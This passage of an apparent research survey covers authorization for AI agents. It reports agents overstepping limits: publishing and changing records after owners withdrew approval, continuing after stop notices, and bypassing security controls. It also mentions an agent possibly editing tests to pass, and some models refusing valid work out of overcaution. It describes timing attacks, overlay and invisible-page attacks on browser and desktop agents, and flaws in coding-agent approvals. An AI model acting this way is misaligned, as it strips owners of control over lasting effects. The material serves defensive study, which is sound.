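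The layout results are the most useful for a designer. The seven agents that failed choose where to click by screen position, while the other three identify the button or link through the structure of the page. A screen position is like a file name, because it can come to point to something else. A reference to the button is more like a file descriptor. The click reaches the button if it is still there, and otherwise normally fails instead of landing on something else. Like a file descriptor, though, the reference doesn't stop the contents from changing, and the same three agents still failed when the price went up.

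Jiang and colleagues tried two defences on one of the agents that had failed every case. Warning the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The second defence was to recheck the page just before acting. The browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model is thinking. If it has recorded any by the time the agent is ready to act, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. This reduced failures from all fourteen cases to none, over ten runs of each case, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

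The result is good, but the test was easy for this kind of defence. Something changed in every case, so a check that stops the agent after any recorded change was likely to pass. Such a check tests for the definition's first condition but not its second. Jiang and colleagues accept that refreshed advertisements and similar updates will cause unnecessary stops, but they didn't measure how many. On a busy news site, these stops might block most of the agent's clicks.

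A gap also remains between the recheck and the click, which they measured at about 0.13 seconds. Suppose the model's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds. A page that schedules one change in advance then has at most a

*w*/(*b* − *a*)

chance of hitting the gap, provided *w* is the smaller of the two. With thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds, this comes to 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, Jiang and colleagues' scheduled changes succeeded 2 times in 1,000 trials with one kind of timing and 3 times in 1,000 with another.

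Those odds are acceptable for reading the news but less so for a bank transfer, especially if a page can try many times. The agent can't by itself stop a page from changing between the check and the action, because browsers have no general way for an outside program to freeze a page. Jiang and colleagues suggest a new browser feature that would let the agent send an action together with a condition, such as the identity of the button. The browser would check the condition and, if it still held, carry out the action as part of the same step.

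### Desktop agents and changes that don't show

Xu studied agents that control a whole desktop, where both web pages and other programs can interfere. Xu assumes the attacker already has a program running in the user's session. This is a strong assumption, because such a program can often read and change the user's files without involving the agent.

Xu tested three classes of interference, each starting one second after the agent's screenshot. In every class, the agent chose an action that made sense for the screen it had seen. The recheck takes a new screenshot just before the action and compares it with the old one, both around the target and across the whole screen. It also checks for suspicious new windows. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

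| Class of change | Actions redirected without the recheck | Attempts stopped by the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Something new covers the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Another window comes to the front over the target | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| A web page changes with no visible difference | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

Smaller pop-ups never redirected the agent's click, though some stopped it from finishing the task. GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus were also vulnerable, except that bringing another window to the front redirected none of Qwen's clicks, compared with 57.8% of GPT-4o's. Xu had placed the window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen clicked slightly lower, so the result isn't evidence that Qwen was more careful.

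The recheck took less than 0.1 seconds and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, which is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 10%. The trials also took place on a desktop with little other activity. The recheck cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the screen changes outside the area around the target. On the screen Xu used, that is about 64 by 64 pixels, so a playing video or an incoming message could stop the agent.

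The recheck failed in the last row for a different reason, which is that it compares pictures and the pictures were the same. It stopped one attempt only because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. A button can look the same but now send the user's order somewhere else, so looking again doesn't help, even just before the click. Jiang and colleagues' monitor works inside the page and might detect some of these changes, but it can't detect a desktop window that covers the browser. Xu recommends combining the two approaches but hasn't tested them together.

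It is better not to rely on the screen for important actions. If the build agent publishes through the registry's API, it can specify the package, the version and a hash of the files in its request. A window that appears on the screen while the model is thinking can't redirect that request.

### Approvals that never covered the action

In the browser and desktop studies, something changes between the check and the action. Published security advisories show that approvals often fail without any such change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen advisories about flaws, since fixed, in OpenClaw, Claude Code and the AI code editor Cursor. In each case, a user or policy had approved something, and the product could then go beyond that approval and do something with a lasting effect. The collection excludes cases where an agent forged an approval or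 gave itself one, so settings that an agent can rewrite are a separate problem.

In five of the seventeen, an approval remained in effect after a change. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes how Cursor users could approve a harmless MCP server in a shared project, and someone else with write access could later change the command it ran without triggering a new prompt. In GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), OpenClaw could run a script whose contents had changed since it was approved, because the approval covered the command naming the script but not the script's contents.

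Another of the five closely resembles the Unix flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) explains that OpenClaw approved a command in a folder that was really a link, which could point to a different folder by the time the command ran.

The script flaw took several attempts to fix. OpenClaw's developers released a first fix on 7 March 2026, but it didn't cover every program that can run a script. Two days later, GitLab reports, they extended it to two more, so that OpenClaw compares the script with a snapshot taken at approval and refuses to run it if it has changed. GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), published on 13 March, described the same flaw with still other script runners. Adding programs to a list one at a time leaves the flaw in place for any program the developers haven't thought of. It would be safer to refuse any approved command when the system can't tell which file it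 will run.

In the other twelve advisories, nothing had to change. In one, a Claude Code user approved a specific version of a plugin, but Claude Code could instead install the newest code from a branch with the same name as that version. In another, an OpenClaw user chose "Allow Always" for one exact command, and OpenClaw then allowed the same program to run with different arguments (the extra words that tell a program what to do).

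In all twelve cases, the approval did not fully specify the action: it left open the command's arguments in four cases, the program in two, the folder in two and the machine in two. In the remaining two, it left open the settings the command ran with and the version of the plugin. Half of the fixes make the approval record more of the action or show more of it to the person approving. Most of the others compare what is about to run with what the user approved.

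Software makers label many flaws with a code from a standard list of weaknesses, which includes one for TOCTOU flaws. They gave that code to four of the five advisories in which something changed and to none of the twelve. A team that searched its records for timing flaws would therefore have missed most of the collection.

The proportions might differ elsewhere, because thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw. Santos-Grueiro also had to choose which cases to include, and left out four debatable ones. Advisories cover only the flaws that people find and report, and they don't measure how often those flaws do harm. Still, twelve cases are enough to show that timing is only part of the problem. Rechecking the approval immediately before the action wouldn't have helped the user who chose "Allow Always", because the approval was still in force and its stored version allowed the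 command.

Recording exactly which object was approved helps with both kinds of flaw. A hash of the approved script exposes a later edit, and a hash of the approved plugin exposes a branch with a misleading name. Santos-Grueiro's own proposal, commit-time authorization, requires an approval that is still valid and covers the exact action. If the owner approves only "publish version 2.4.1", without naming the files, the agent could upload the wrong ones immediately afterward, and an up-to-date check would still allow it.

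## Checking permission at the moment an action takes effect

Commit-time authorization checks permission at the commit, the moment when a service makes a change permanent. Under Santos-Grueiro's proposed rule, an effect goes through only if at least one complete, current justification covers it at that moment. A justification is an approval together with everything that must be true for the approval to count.

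CommitGate, the program Santos-Grueiro built to apply the rule, checks a request before sending it but leaves the final decision to the service that makes the change. The early check catches many requests that would fail, but its result can go out of date, so the service repeats the check and makes the change in one atomic operation.

In a scripted test on three small services, rereading the resource just before changing it stopped only 3 of 12 unauthorized changes. A full check in the same step as the change stopped all 12. Both methods allowed all 12 authorized changes. A service that runs the full check itself doesn't need CommitGate for safety, though CommitGate can refuse earlier and report which evidence is missing.

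### The five parts of a justification

| Part | Requirement | Release of version 2.4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant (*G*) | Nobody has withdrawn the approval, and it hasn't expired | The owner's approval still stands |
| Current premises (*P*) | The facts behind the approval still hold | The repository hasn't changed since the owner looked |
| Finished dependencies (*D*) | Every step that had to come first is complete | The protected tests have passed |
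| Exact match (*M*) | The approval covers this operation, target and content | The files' hash and the registry's address match |
| Allowed path (*E*) | The line of work behind the action may still act | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

Let *c* be the exact effect, σ the state of the systems at the commit, and 𝒥 the set of justifications on offer. The effect may go through only if

∃*J* ∈ 𝒥: *G*(*J*, σ) ∧ *P*(*J*, σ) ∧ *D*(*J*, σ) ∧ *M*(*J*, *c*) ∧ *E*(*J*, σ).

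At least one justification must pass all five tests by itself at the moment of the change. So if two maintainers each approve the release and one changes their mind, the other's approval still covers it. An owner who wants to require two approvals has to write that into the policy.

The policy also determines which parts an action needs. Every policy must require a live grant and an exact match, and a simple database change may need nothing else. Each part comes from the service responsible for it, such as test results from the test server. The agent passes along only an identifier for the justification.

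Some permissions depend on a total that other agents keep changing, such as spending against a purchase limit that sub-agents share. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, points out that such a total can also change while a person considers a request. If a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, another agent may spend the last one before the person answers. The system has to reserve the credit when it asks for approval, or check the total again when the action takes effect. Locking the whole system would also work, but it would make unrelated tasks wait.

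### A mixture of two approvals

Suppose an agent needs approval to change a support ticket. A reviewer gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The reviewer reads the new version and gives approval 4, but soon withdraws it. Nobody has withdrawn approval 3, but it was for version 7, which is no longer current.

| Evidence | Live grant? | Matches version 8? |
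|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| Grant from approval 3, version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes |

The system should refuse the change, because no approval in force was for version 8. But a system that checks each part separately could accept the mixture in the last row. It tests

(∃*J*: *G*(*J*, σ)) ∧ (∃*J*: *P*(*J*, σ)) ∧ …,

which allows a different *J* in each bracket. A designer could make this mistake by keeping live approvals in one table and confirmed versions in another, then looking for a match in each.

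To prevent the system from accepting a mixture of claims from different justifications, each claim must carry its justification's identifier, and the system must reject any set of claims whose identifiers differ. This safeguard doesn't block a change that has a complete approval. If the reviewer hadn't withdrawn approval 4, the system would still reject the mixture, but it would accept approval 4 with its own evidence.

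When Santos-Grueiro tried a mixture of this kind on an agent built with LangChain, a popular agent framework, the identifier check rejected it. Without the check, the change went through. This was a constructed case, and none of the seventeen advisories involves such a mixture. Still, the fix took only seven lines of code in the part that evaluates the evidence, so a designer has little reason to leave it out.

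### What an If-Match check leaves out

Web services can already make a change conditional. The server gives each version of a resource a tag. When requesting a change, a client can send back the tag it last received in a field called If-Match, and the server makes the change only if the tag is still current. Fielding and Reschke (2014) explain in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* that such conditions prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client overwrites another's work. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, keeps the mechanism.

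If-Match can enforce the premise that the ticket is still at version 7, but not the approval, because withdrawing an approval doesn't change the ticket or its tag. Santos-Grueiro tested this with approvals in one service and tickets in another. The reservations in the last column solve this problem for separate services.

| Case | If-Match | Reread both services, then write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
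| Nothing changes | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| The owner withdraws approval before the last check | Applied without authority | Refused | Refused |
| The owner withdraws approval after the last check | Applied without authority | Applied without authority | Refused |
| A new approval replaces the old one | Applied | Applied | Applied |

Each result was the same in all 15 runs. Rereading both services catches a withdrawal that has already happened, but permission could still be withdrawn in the gap before the write, which is much like the gap between `access` and `open` on Unix.

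A version number can also cover more than the action depends on. If a colleague adds an unrelated comment to the ticket, its version changes and If-Match blocks a harmless update. In nine test cases where only something irrelevant had changed, checks limited to the relevant facts allowed all nine actions, while checks that used one counter for the whole service refused them all.

### Approvals in LangChain

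LangChain can pause an agent when the model requests a write and continue after a person approves it. In the version Santos-Grueiro tested, it didn't reread the approval policy or the state of the ticket before carrying out the write. The model has no turn between the approval and the write, so it can't catch a change that happens in between.

Santos-Grueiro gave five models five tasks each and had the owner change something relevant during the pause. In the 23 runs that reached that point, LangChain carried out all 28 waiting writes, although none was still authorized. In matching runs with an added check in the agent and another in the ticket service, the system refused all 28. This shows that LangChain's approval step alone gives no protection against such a change, but 28 out of 28 isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, because the change always came at the worst moment.

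The added check still let approved writes through. In a wider set of runs, the models attempted 131 writes. The system applied all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69.

One group of refusals is debatable. All five models sometimes sent two writes together, both approved at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the system refused the second. The refusal is right if the reviewer would have wanted to see the new version, but unhelpful if they meant to approve the pair. A designer who expects such pairs could let the reviewer approve them as a single change.

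Other products recheck some of the five parts. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, looks up a decision tied to both the call and a fingerprint of its arguments. When Claude Code opens a file, it rechecks where the path leads. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs every pending action once the user confirms.

### Reservations across two services

If one database holds both the approval and the resource, it can check and write in a single transaction. When they are in different services, the approval can change while the other service is making the write. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use lease on one exact effect:

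1. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation. It specifies the approval, the policy version, the exact effect, the resource's version, an expiry time and a number that the service will never use again.
2. CommitGate sends the reservation to the service that holds the resource, along with the request.
3. That service checks the reservation, makes the change and records the number as used, all in one transaction.

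The resource service doesn't have to contact the approval service during the write, but an issued reservation can outlast the approval. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12. The owner withdrew the approval at tick 11, and the reservation still worked through tick 12. The resource service refused it at tick 13, and also refused any second use.

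Differences between clocks can lengthen the delay. Let τ be the reservation's lifetime and ε the most that either service's clock can differ from the true time. In the worst case, the approval service's clock is fast by ε, so it sets the expiry too late, and the resource service's clock is slow by ε, so it notices the expiry too late. The reservation can then remain usable for up to

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issues it. With a 30-second lifetime and clocks accurate to half a second, an owner who withdraws approval just after the reservation is issued could see the release go out 31 seconds later. With a lifetime of 300 milliseconds and clocks accurate to 1 millisecond, the limit is 302 milliseconds.

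Short lifetimes are practical if the system requests the reservation just before the write, after the person has decided. Santos-Grueiro had sixteen clients change separate resources through two cloud machines. With a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, 96.75% of the changes completed, and with 300 milliseconds, at least 99.69% completed in every repetition. But when sixteen workers shared one client process on a desktop computer, they took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost every 100-millisecond reservation expired. A builder should measure this delay before choosing τ.

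A longer lifetime doesn't help when all the clients try to change the same resource. With sixteen clients, the first change moved the resource to a new version, so the other fifteen reservations no longer matched and only 6.25% of the requests succeeded.

Immediate revocation needs more coordination between the services. Withdrawing approval could cancel the reservation at the resource service, with the approval service reporting success only after the resource service confirms the cancellation. Alternatively, the two services could commit together, with the approval service blocking changes to the approval until the write is complete. Both arrangements make one service wait for the other, so a network failure could delay the withdrawal or the work.

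*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a design that checks again for revocation at the final step. When Santos-Grueiro ran it, it refused a permit whose underlying approval had been withdrawn. A reservation would have allowed that permit until expiry. However, the design accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that had reached version 8. Designers comparing such systems should test both withdrawn approvals and outdated versions.

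### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro wrote a mathematical model of the rule and proved its main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The collection contains 139 theorems, including 20 counterexamples that show where a guarantee would fail without one of its assumptions.

The main theorem shows that every change the service makes has a justification that was valid at that commit, no matter how owners revoke approvals, change resources or cancel work between commits. Another theorem shows that a reservation allows only the effect it specifies, works only once and obeys the τ + 2ε limit. The proofs also rule out mixtures like the one in the ticket example, provided that issuers are honest, no two justifications share an identifier and the policy requires a premise.

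These guarantees rest on several further assumptions:

- Every protected change goes through the check.
- The check and the change are one atomic operation.
- The policy includes every fact that matters.
- Nobody can forge a claim.
- The clocks stay within their stated error.

The proofs cover the model, not the Python programs that implement it. They leave out crashes and policy changes, and they assume that the service never loses its record of which reservations it has accepted. Restoring an old backup could break that assumption.

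The two prototypes that use separate services also differ from the model. The theorem about mixtures assumes that each justification records the version its approver had in mind, but one prototype takes that version from what the agent observed. The test made the two versions the same, which a builder can't count on in practice.

### The added delay

CommitGate's early check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a direct check of the same policy, based on averaged differences between median times. The extra time comes from how CommitGate packages evidence and excludes reservations, which both versions used. The whole process, including issuing and using the reservation, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. As with other checks on each call, the delay is small compared with the time the model takes to run.

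Refusing harmless work is a larger drawback. In *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), the user approves a fixed list of actions before the agent starts. The strictest setting, which required an exact match with that list, lowered the share of harmless tasks that agents completed by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. An exact match is easier to require for one release at the end of a job than for every step of an investigation.

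### Binding consent to what runs

An exact match protects the owner only if they knew what they were approving. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, examines coding agents that write the description in their own approval prompts. An agent under an attacker's control could describe a harmless change and run a different command. Weng calls the missing protection consent integrity and gives it four conditions:

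- A trusted component outside the agent writes the description from the real action.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go.
- The agent can't alter the prompt or answer it.
- The approval covers only the action the person saw.

For the last condition, Weng's prototype records a hash of the exact action and blocks any action that doesn't match it. It blocked all three swaps in a small demonstration. The prototype assumes that every action passes through it and that the agent can't interfere with the prompt, so a builder would have to ensure both.

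Describing the action accurately proved harder. Of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary Unix tools, the prototype let 10.0% through without a warning, all involving tools it trusted. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect, which would trigger a great many prompts. Trusting more tools would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through.

Weng's hash provides the exact match but doesn't test the other parts of a justification. If the owner approves an upload and then withdraws the approval, the hash still matches. Commit-time authorization would refuse the upload, but it relies on the owner having seen an accurate description, so a sound system needs both methods.

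In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) tested partial checks against the full check. A program altered the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions after approval, making 4,403 of them invalid. Comparing only the action let through 60.5% of the invalid ones, and comparing only the surrounding authority let through 39.0%. Comparing both stopped all the invalid actions and allowed every valid one. The full check was built to detect these kinds of changes, so the result supports combining the checks but doesn't measure how well they protect against unfamiliar problems.

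Even approving the exact call may not be specific enough. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes how an approved call can have a different effect later, for instance if someone joins a mailing list before the agent writes to it. For a sensitive message, the system should therefore check the actual recipients against the approved ones again at the commit.

### Where the guarantee stops

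The check covers only actions that pass through it, so a registry password left in an old script would let the build agent publish without any justification. Tong and colleagues require the operator to list every credential, process and network route that could produce a protected effect. Their test covered all 39 items on such a list, but AID-Guard can't detect a route the operator left off.

The check also cannot enforce a fact that the policy omits. Shu's system stopped all 1,200 attacks in a group involving facts it was designed to check, but 25% of a broader set of 2,560 attacks still caused an invalid effect. Many of these depended on facts outside its policy, such as where data came from. Shu also reports a 44.5% failure rate for a reimplementation of CommitGate, a commit-time check. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and service, and that the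 attacks also tested facts outside the original design. The figure is therefore better evidence of the danger of an incomplete policy than of how well CommitGate works.

A service that issues false evidence can defeat the check. CommitGate's early check passed on all three test services when Santos-Grueiro rigged the component that looks up current facts to return false answers. Accepting each kind of claim only from the service responsible for it limits the damage. A compromised test server could then report that failed tests had passed, but it couldn't forge the owner's approval.

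### Services that offer no atomic operation

Many outside services can't check an approval and make a change in one step. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts services by how much control they allow. The paper's system, EffectMatch, compares the changes an action produced with the changes the owner approved, and lets later steps continue only if the two sets match.

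| What the service allows | What the builder can do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a change before it becomes permanent | Inspect all the resulting changes, then commit or discard them | Changes outside the area under inspection |
| Recognising repeated requests, with all requests going through one gateway | Build each request from the approval, attach an identifier and check the result | A withdrawal that arrives after the gateway has submitted the request |
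| Neither | Restrict the requests, check the result and stop later steps if it is wrong or unclear | A harmful change that the system can't undo |

Holding a change is useful because an approved command can have side effects. For example, a database might automatically create a notification when an agent marks an invoice as paid. EffectMatch runs the command inside an open transaction, finds the extra record and cancels the whole transaction. It stopped all 27 database runs that had an extra, missing or incorrect change, while a rule that checked only the command allowed them all. The method requires someone to specify the correct outcome beforehand, which is easier for an invoice than for an open-ended repair.

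When a service can't hold changes, the main danger is retrying a request whose outcome is unclear. AID-Guard allows a replacement request only after the service confirms that the original had no effect and will be rejected if it arrives late. In tests with the payment company Stripe, including 10 crash recoveries and 30 races between confirming and cancelling a payment, no payment happened twice.

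If the service offers neither an atomic change nor reliable handling of repeated requests, AID-Guard still lets the agent send the request. But if the service's response is unclear, AID-Guard counts the approval as used and doesn't allow an automatic retry or replacement. If a registry lacks both features, it is safer for the owner to do the final upload. If the agent must do the upload and the connection fails, the system should hold any announcement or dependent release until someone has checked the registry.

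## What agents do when their permissions change

A check at the commit can stop an unauthorized release whatever the agent does, but many services have no such check. Where one exists, the agent may respond to a refusal by looking for a permitted way to finish or by sending the same request again. It therefore matters whether an agent that knows the rule follows it after the owner withdraws permission.

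### Eighteen tasks with a change partway through

Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change on a test service. The agent's standing instructions allowed that change only while the owner's approval, and the conditions it depended on, still held. The agent read the records and prepared the change. As soon as it finished preparing, and before it sent the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions.

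In some runs, the agent received no signal that its permissions had changed. In others, a factual notice of the change came with the result of the preparation step. In the rest, the agent received no notice but had a tool for looking up the current status. Each model faced two different permission changes per task, which makes 36 runs for each condition. The service didn't check the approval in these runs, so any change the agent sent went through. The table shows how often the agent completed the task by making an unauthorized change.

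| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has smaller denominators because Anthropic's API refused some of its requests under a cybersecurity filter that also blocks harmless security work. The filter blocked every run on three tasks and no runs on six others, so the remaining runs aren't a random sample.

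A general reluctance to act doesn't explain the low numbers in the notice column. When nothing changed, GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 of their runs, Gemma completed 70, and Qwen completed 55.

### What the agents could have found out

The no-signal column overstates how disobedient the agents were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the owner withdrew the approval or cancelled the line of work, and the agent couldn't have found this out with its ordinary tools. Finishing the task in those runs meant making an unauthorized change.

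The other 14 changes are a fairer test because the agent could have discovered any of them by reading again or waiting. They affected the version of a record, a step that had to finish first, or the page element the action applied to. Even the strongest models relied on what they had read earlier and made the unauthorized change more often than not. GPT did so in 8 of the 14 runs, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

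The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Gemma in 6, while Qwen never did. Fable checked it in 13 of 27 runs.

Notices worked much better, and some of the remaining failures were due to timing. In 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions, Qwen had sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared runs with and without a notice, using pairs in which the model behaved identically up to the change and the notice arrived before the model sent anything.

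| Model | Pairs | Unauthorized, no signal | Unauthorized, notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Sonnet | 34 | 29 | 0 |
| Fable | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Qwen | 22 | 14 | 3 |

Gemma's eight runs are the clearest cases of a model going ahead despite having been given both the rule and notice of the change. The tasks were artificial and each ran only once per condition, so a difference of two or three runs means little, but the notice had a far larger effect than that.

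Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a separate test, the models saw a prepared action and a record of whether its authorization was still valid, and could only commit or abort. GPT committed 4 of 215 invalid actions, and Sonnet and Gemma committed none. Of the 54 valid actions, Sonnet committed 22, Gemma committed 25, and GPT committed none because it would not commit without another check, which the test didn't allow. An agent that receives news about its permissions needs a way to confirm them, or it may abandon work that the owner still wants.

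### Publishing after the approval has gone

Two longer tasks resemble the failing build. Santos-Grueiro had agents running on OpenHands fix real bugs from the history of Requests, a widely used Python library, then test and publish the fixes. Each agent had separate approvals for "production", the live release, and "staging", a trial release. Its instructions named a command for checking an approval's status and told it to publish to staging if it lost approval for production. The owner withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it.

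The three strongest models, GPT, Fable and Sonnet, each made four runs per condition.

| Production approval | Does the service check it? | Result of the 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Still stands | Yes | 12 published to production |
| Withdrawn without a signal | No | 12 published to production without authority |
| Withdrawn without a signal | Yes | 11 published to staging, 1 stopped |
| Withdrawn with a notice | Yes | 12 published to staging |

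None of these agents used the status command before first trying to publish, although their instructions mentioned it. Nothing else prevented them from publishing after approval was withdrawn. The code in those 12 unauthorized releases passed its tests, so an owner who looked only at the test results would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The use of staging is encouraging, but the instructions had said exactly when to use it, so the result doesn't show whether agents would find a permitted alternative by themselves, or keep to it if a forbidden option looked easier. Gemma and Qwen published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because of errors or the request limit, so their results add little evidence either way.

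The owner of the failing build could copy this arrangement by allowing the agent from the start to prepare a draft release. If the agent later loses approval to publish, it can still put the finished fix in a draft.

### Telling a working agent to stop

A notice that simply orders the agent to stop has worked less well, at least with older models. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine health check to run on a server. After the first or second command, they received a notice that any automated agent must issue no further commands. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini continued in all 40 runs, issuing about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job.

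These two models mentioned the notice in none of 20 runs when it was at the end of a command's output. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 runs but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the notice in the command's output. Notices worked better before the job began. A similar one shown at login led four models, including these three, to withdraw in 66 of 80 runs.

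Four of Santos-Grueiro's five models are much newer, which may explain part of the difference. But Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024, like the GPT-4o models, and it also made far fewer unauthorized changes when a notice reached it in time. The set-ups also differ in what the agent knew beforehand. Santos-Grueiro's agents already had the rule in their standing instructions, and the notice supplied a fact that made it apply. Munirathinam's agents received an unexpected order, in many runs inside a tool's output. An agent that resists prompt injection should be wary of such an order, since anyone who can write to that output could forge one and halt the task.

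Munirathinam also tested a harness that ended the run as soon as a stop notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, as designed. Without it, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

An agent that learns only that its call failed will often repeat it. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LEANGUARD*, using simulated customer-service tasks and five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their system checks each call against formal rules. In one version, a refusal said only that the call had not run. In the other, it named the broken rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

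| | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 | 48 |

The last row went from 5.5% to 9.1% of the refused actions. Both shares are low partly because some of those actions had no permitted version, so the right response was to drop them. The share of tasks completed rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. The clearest benefit of the fuller message was fewer wasted calls.

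Larger models seem to need less help when a write is blocked. When the added check in Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests blocked a write because the owner had changed something, GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma reread the ticket before doing anything else in all 20 of their runs. They then made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones. Qwen tended to resend the same write.

A model that obeys a withdrawal can still be poor at finding what remains permitted. In some runs of the service study, the service checked permission, and in 42 of these per model the agent could still finish properly, for example by renewing an approval's out-of-date condition. GPT did so in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable did so in 29, which was every such run the filter let through. Sonnet never made an unauthorized change after a notice but left more than half of these tasks unfinished, while Gemma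 ignored some notices but finished most of the tasks properly.

The designer can decide in advance what an agent should do after a refusal. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, treats refusals as a normal part of the work. In one mode, the agent tells the user which access was denied and asks for it. In another, it suggests a way to do the task without that resource or asks the user how to proceed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that the exact wording also affected whether agents gave up when a search tool refused to answer.

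Hints can also show an agent how to get around a restriction. If a refusal includes the hint that publishing requires passing tests, and the build agent can edit the tests, it could change them so that they pass. A safer hint names a step the agent is allowed to take, such as asking the owner.

### Overstepping when nothing has changed

Agents also overstep limits that have been in place since the start of a task, and a notice that permissions have changed does not address those cases. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs on AuthorizationBench. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its reasoning effort and the harness.

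The averages for low and high effort are nearly identical, but individual models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. A single clean run is also weak evidence that an agent will stay within its permissions. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the 720 cases.

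Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, even after adjustment for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the field of work, but the association may not be causal. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after it had first overstepped, so the answer could not have prevented that first overstep. The user was also a model instructed to refuse anything outside the grant, whereas a real owner might be asleep or might say yes.

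Reports from ordinary use describe the same kinds of behaviour. *Babysitting AI Agents* draws on 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, mostly in communities about coding agents and locally run models. A model sorted the posts and found 4,367 that described an agent mishandling delegated work. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, some of which directly concerned permission.

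| What the agent did | Failures reported |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 763 |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 |
| Bypassed or disabled a security control | 88 |
| Created unnecessary sub-agents or gave them too much permission | 42 |

The counts show that these failures happen but not how often, because people choose what to post. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, how often people had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it was reported on Reddit. Five of the 17 people asked about bypassed security controls had experienced this failure. Participants rated it among the most serious, and they generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice.

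Survey respondents most often said that after a failure they would change the agent's instructions. People who had experienced a failure were less likely to think of restricting permissions than people who had only imagined one, even though a restriction would hold if the agent ignored its instructions.

Developers have also reported agents working around restrictions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases among 695 documented incidents.

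### Sending the notice

When the owner withdraws approval for version 2.4.1, the system should update the enforcement point before it tells the agent. If it tells the agent first, the agent briefly knows that it is about to lose a permission it can still use.

A notice of a permission change should come from the harness, through a channel that web pages and tool output can't write to. The agent's standing instructions should already explain what such a notice means. The notice should state what changed and what the agent may still do. For a build agent, it might read: "The owner withdrew approval to publish version 2.4.1 at 15:10. You may still edit the repository and prepare a draft release." The agent needs separate permission to prepare the draft, or that action will be refused too.

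An older message in the prompt may still describe the approval as current, so the notice should state that it replaces that message. The harness should repeat the notice whenever it shortens the conversation. Most of the models in the service study seldom looked up the status themselves, so the harness can look it up just before a consequential step and put the result in the prompt.

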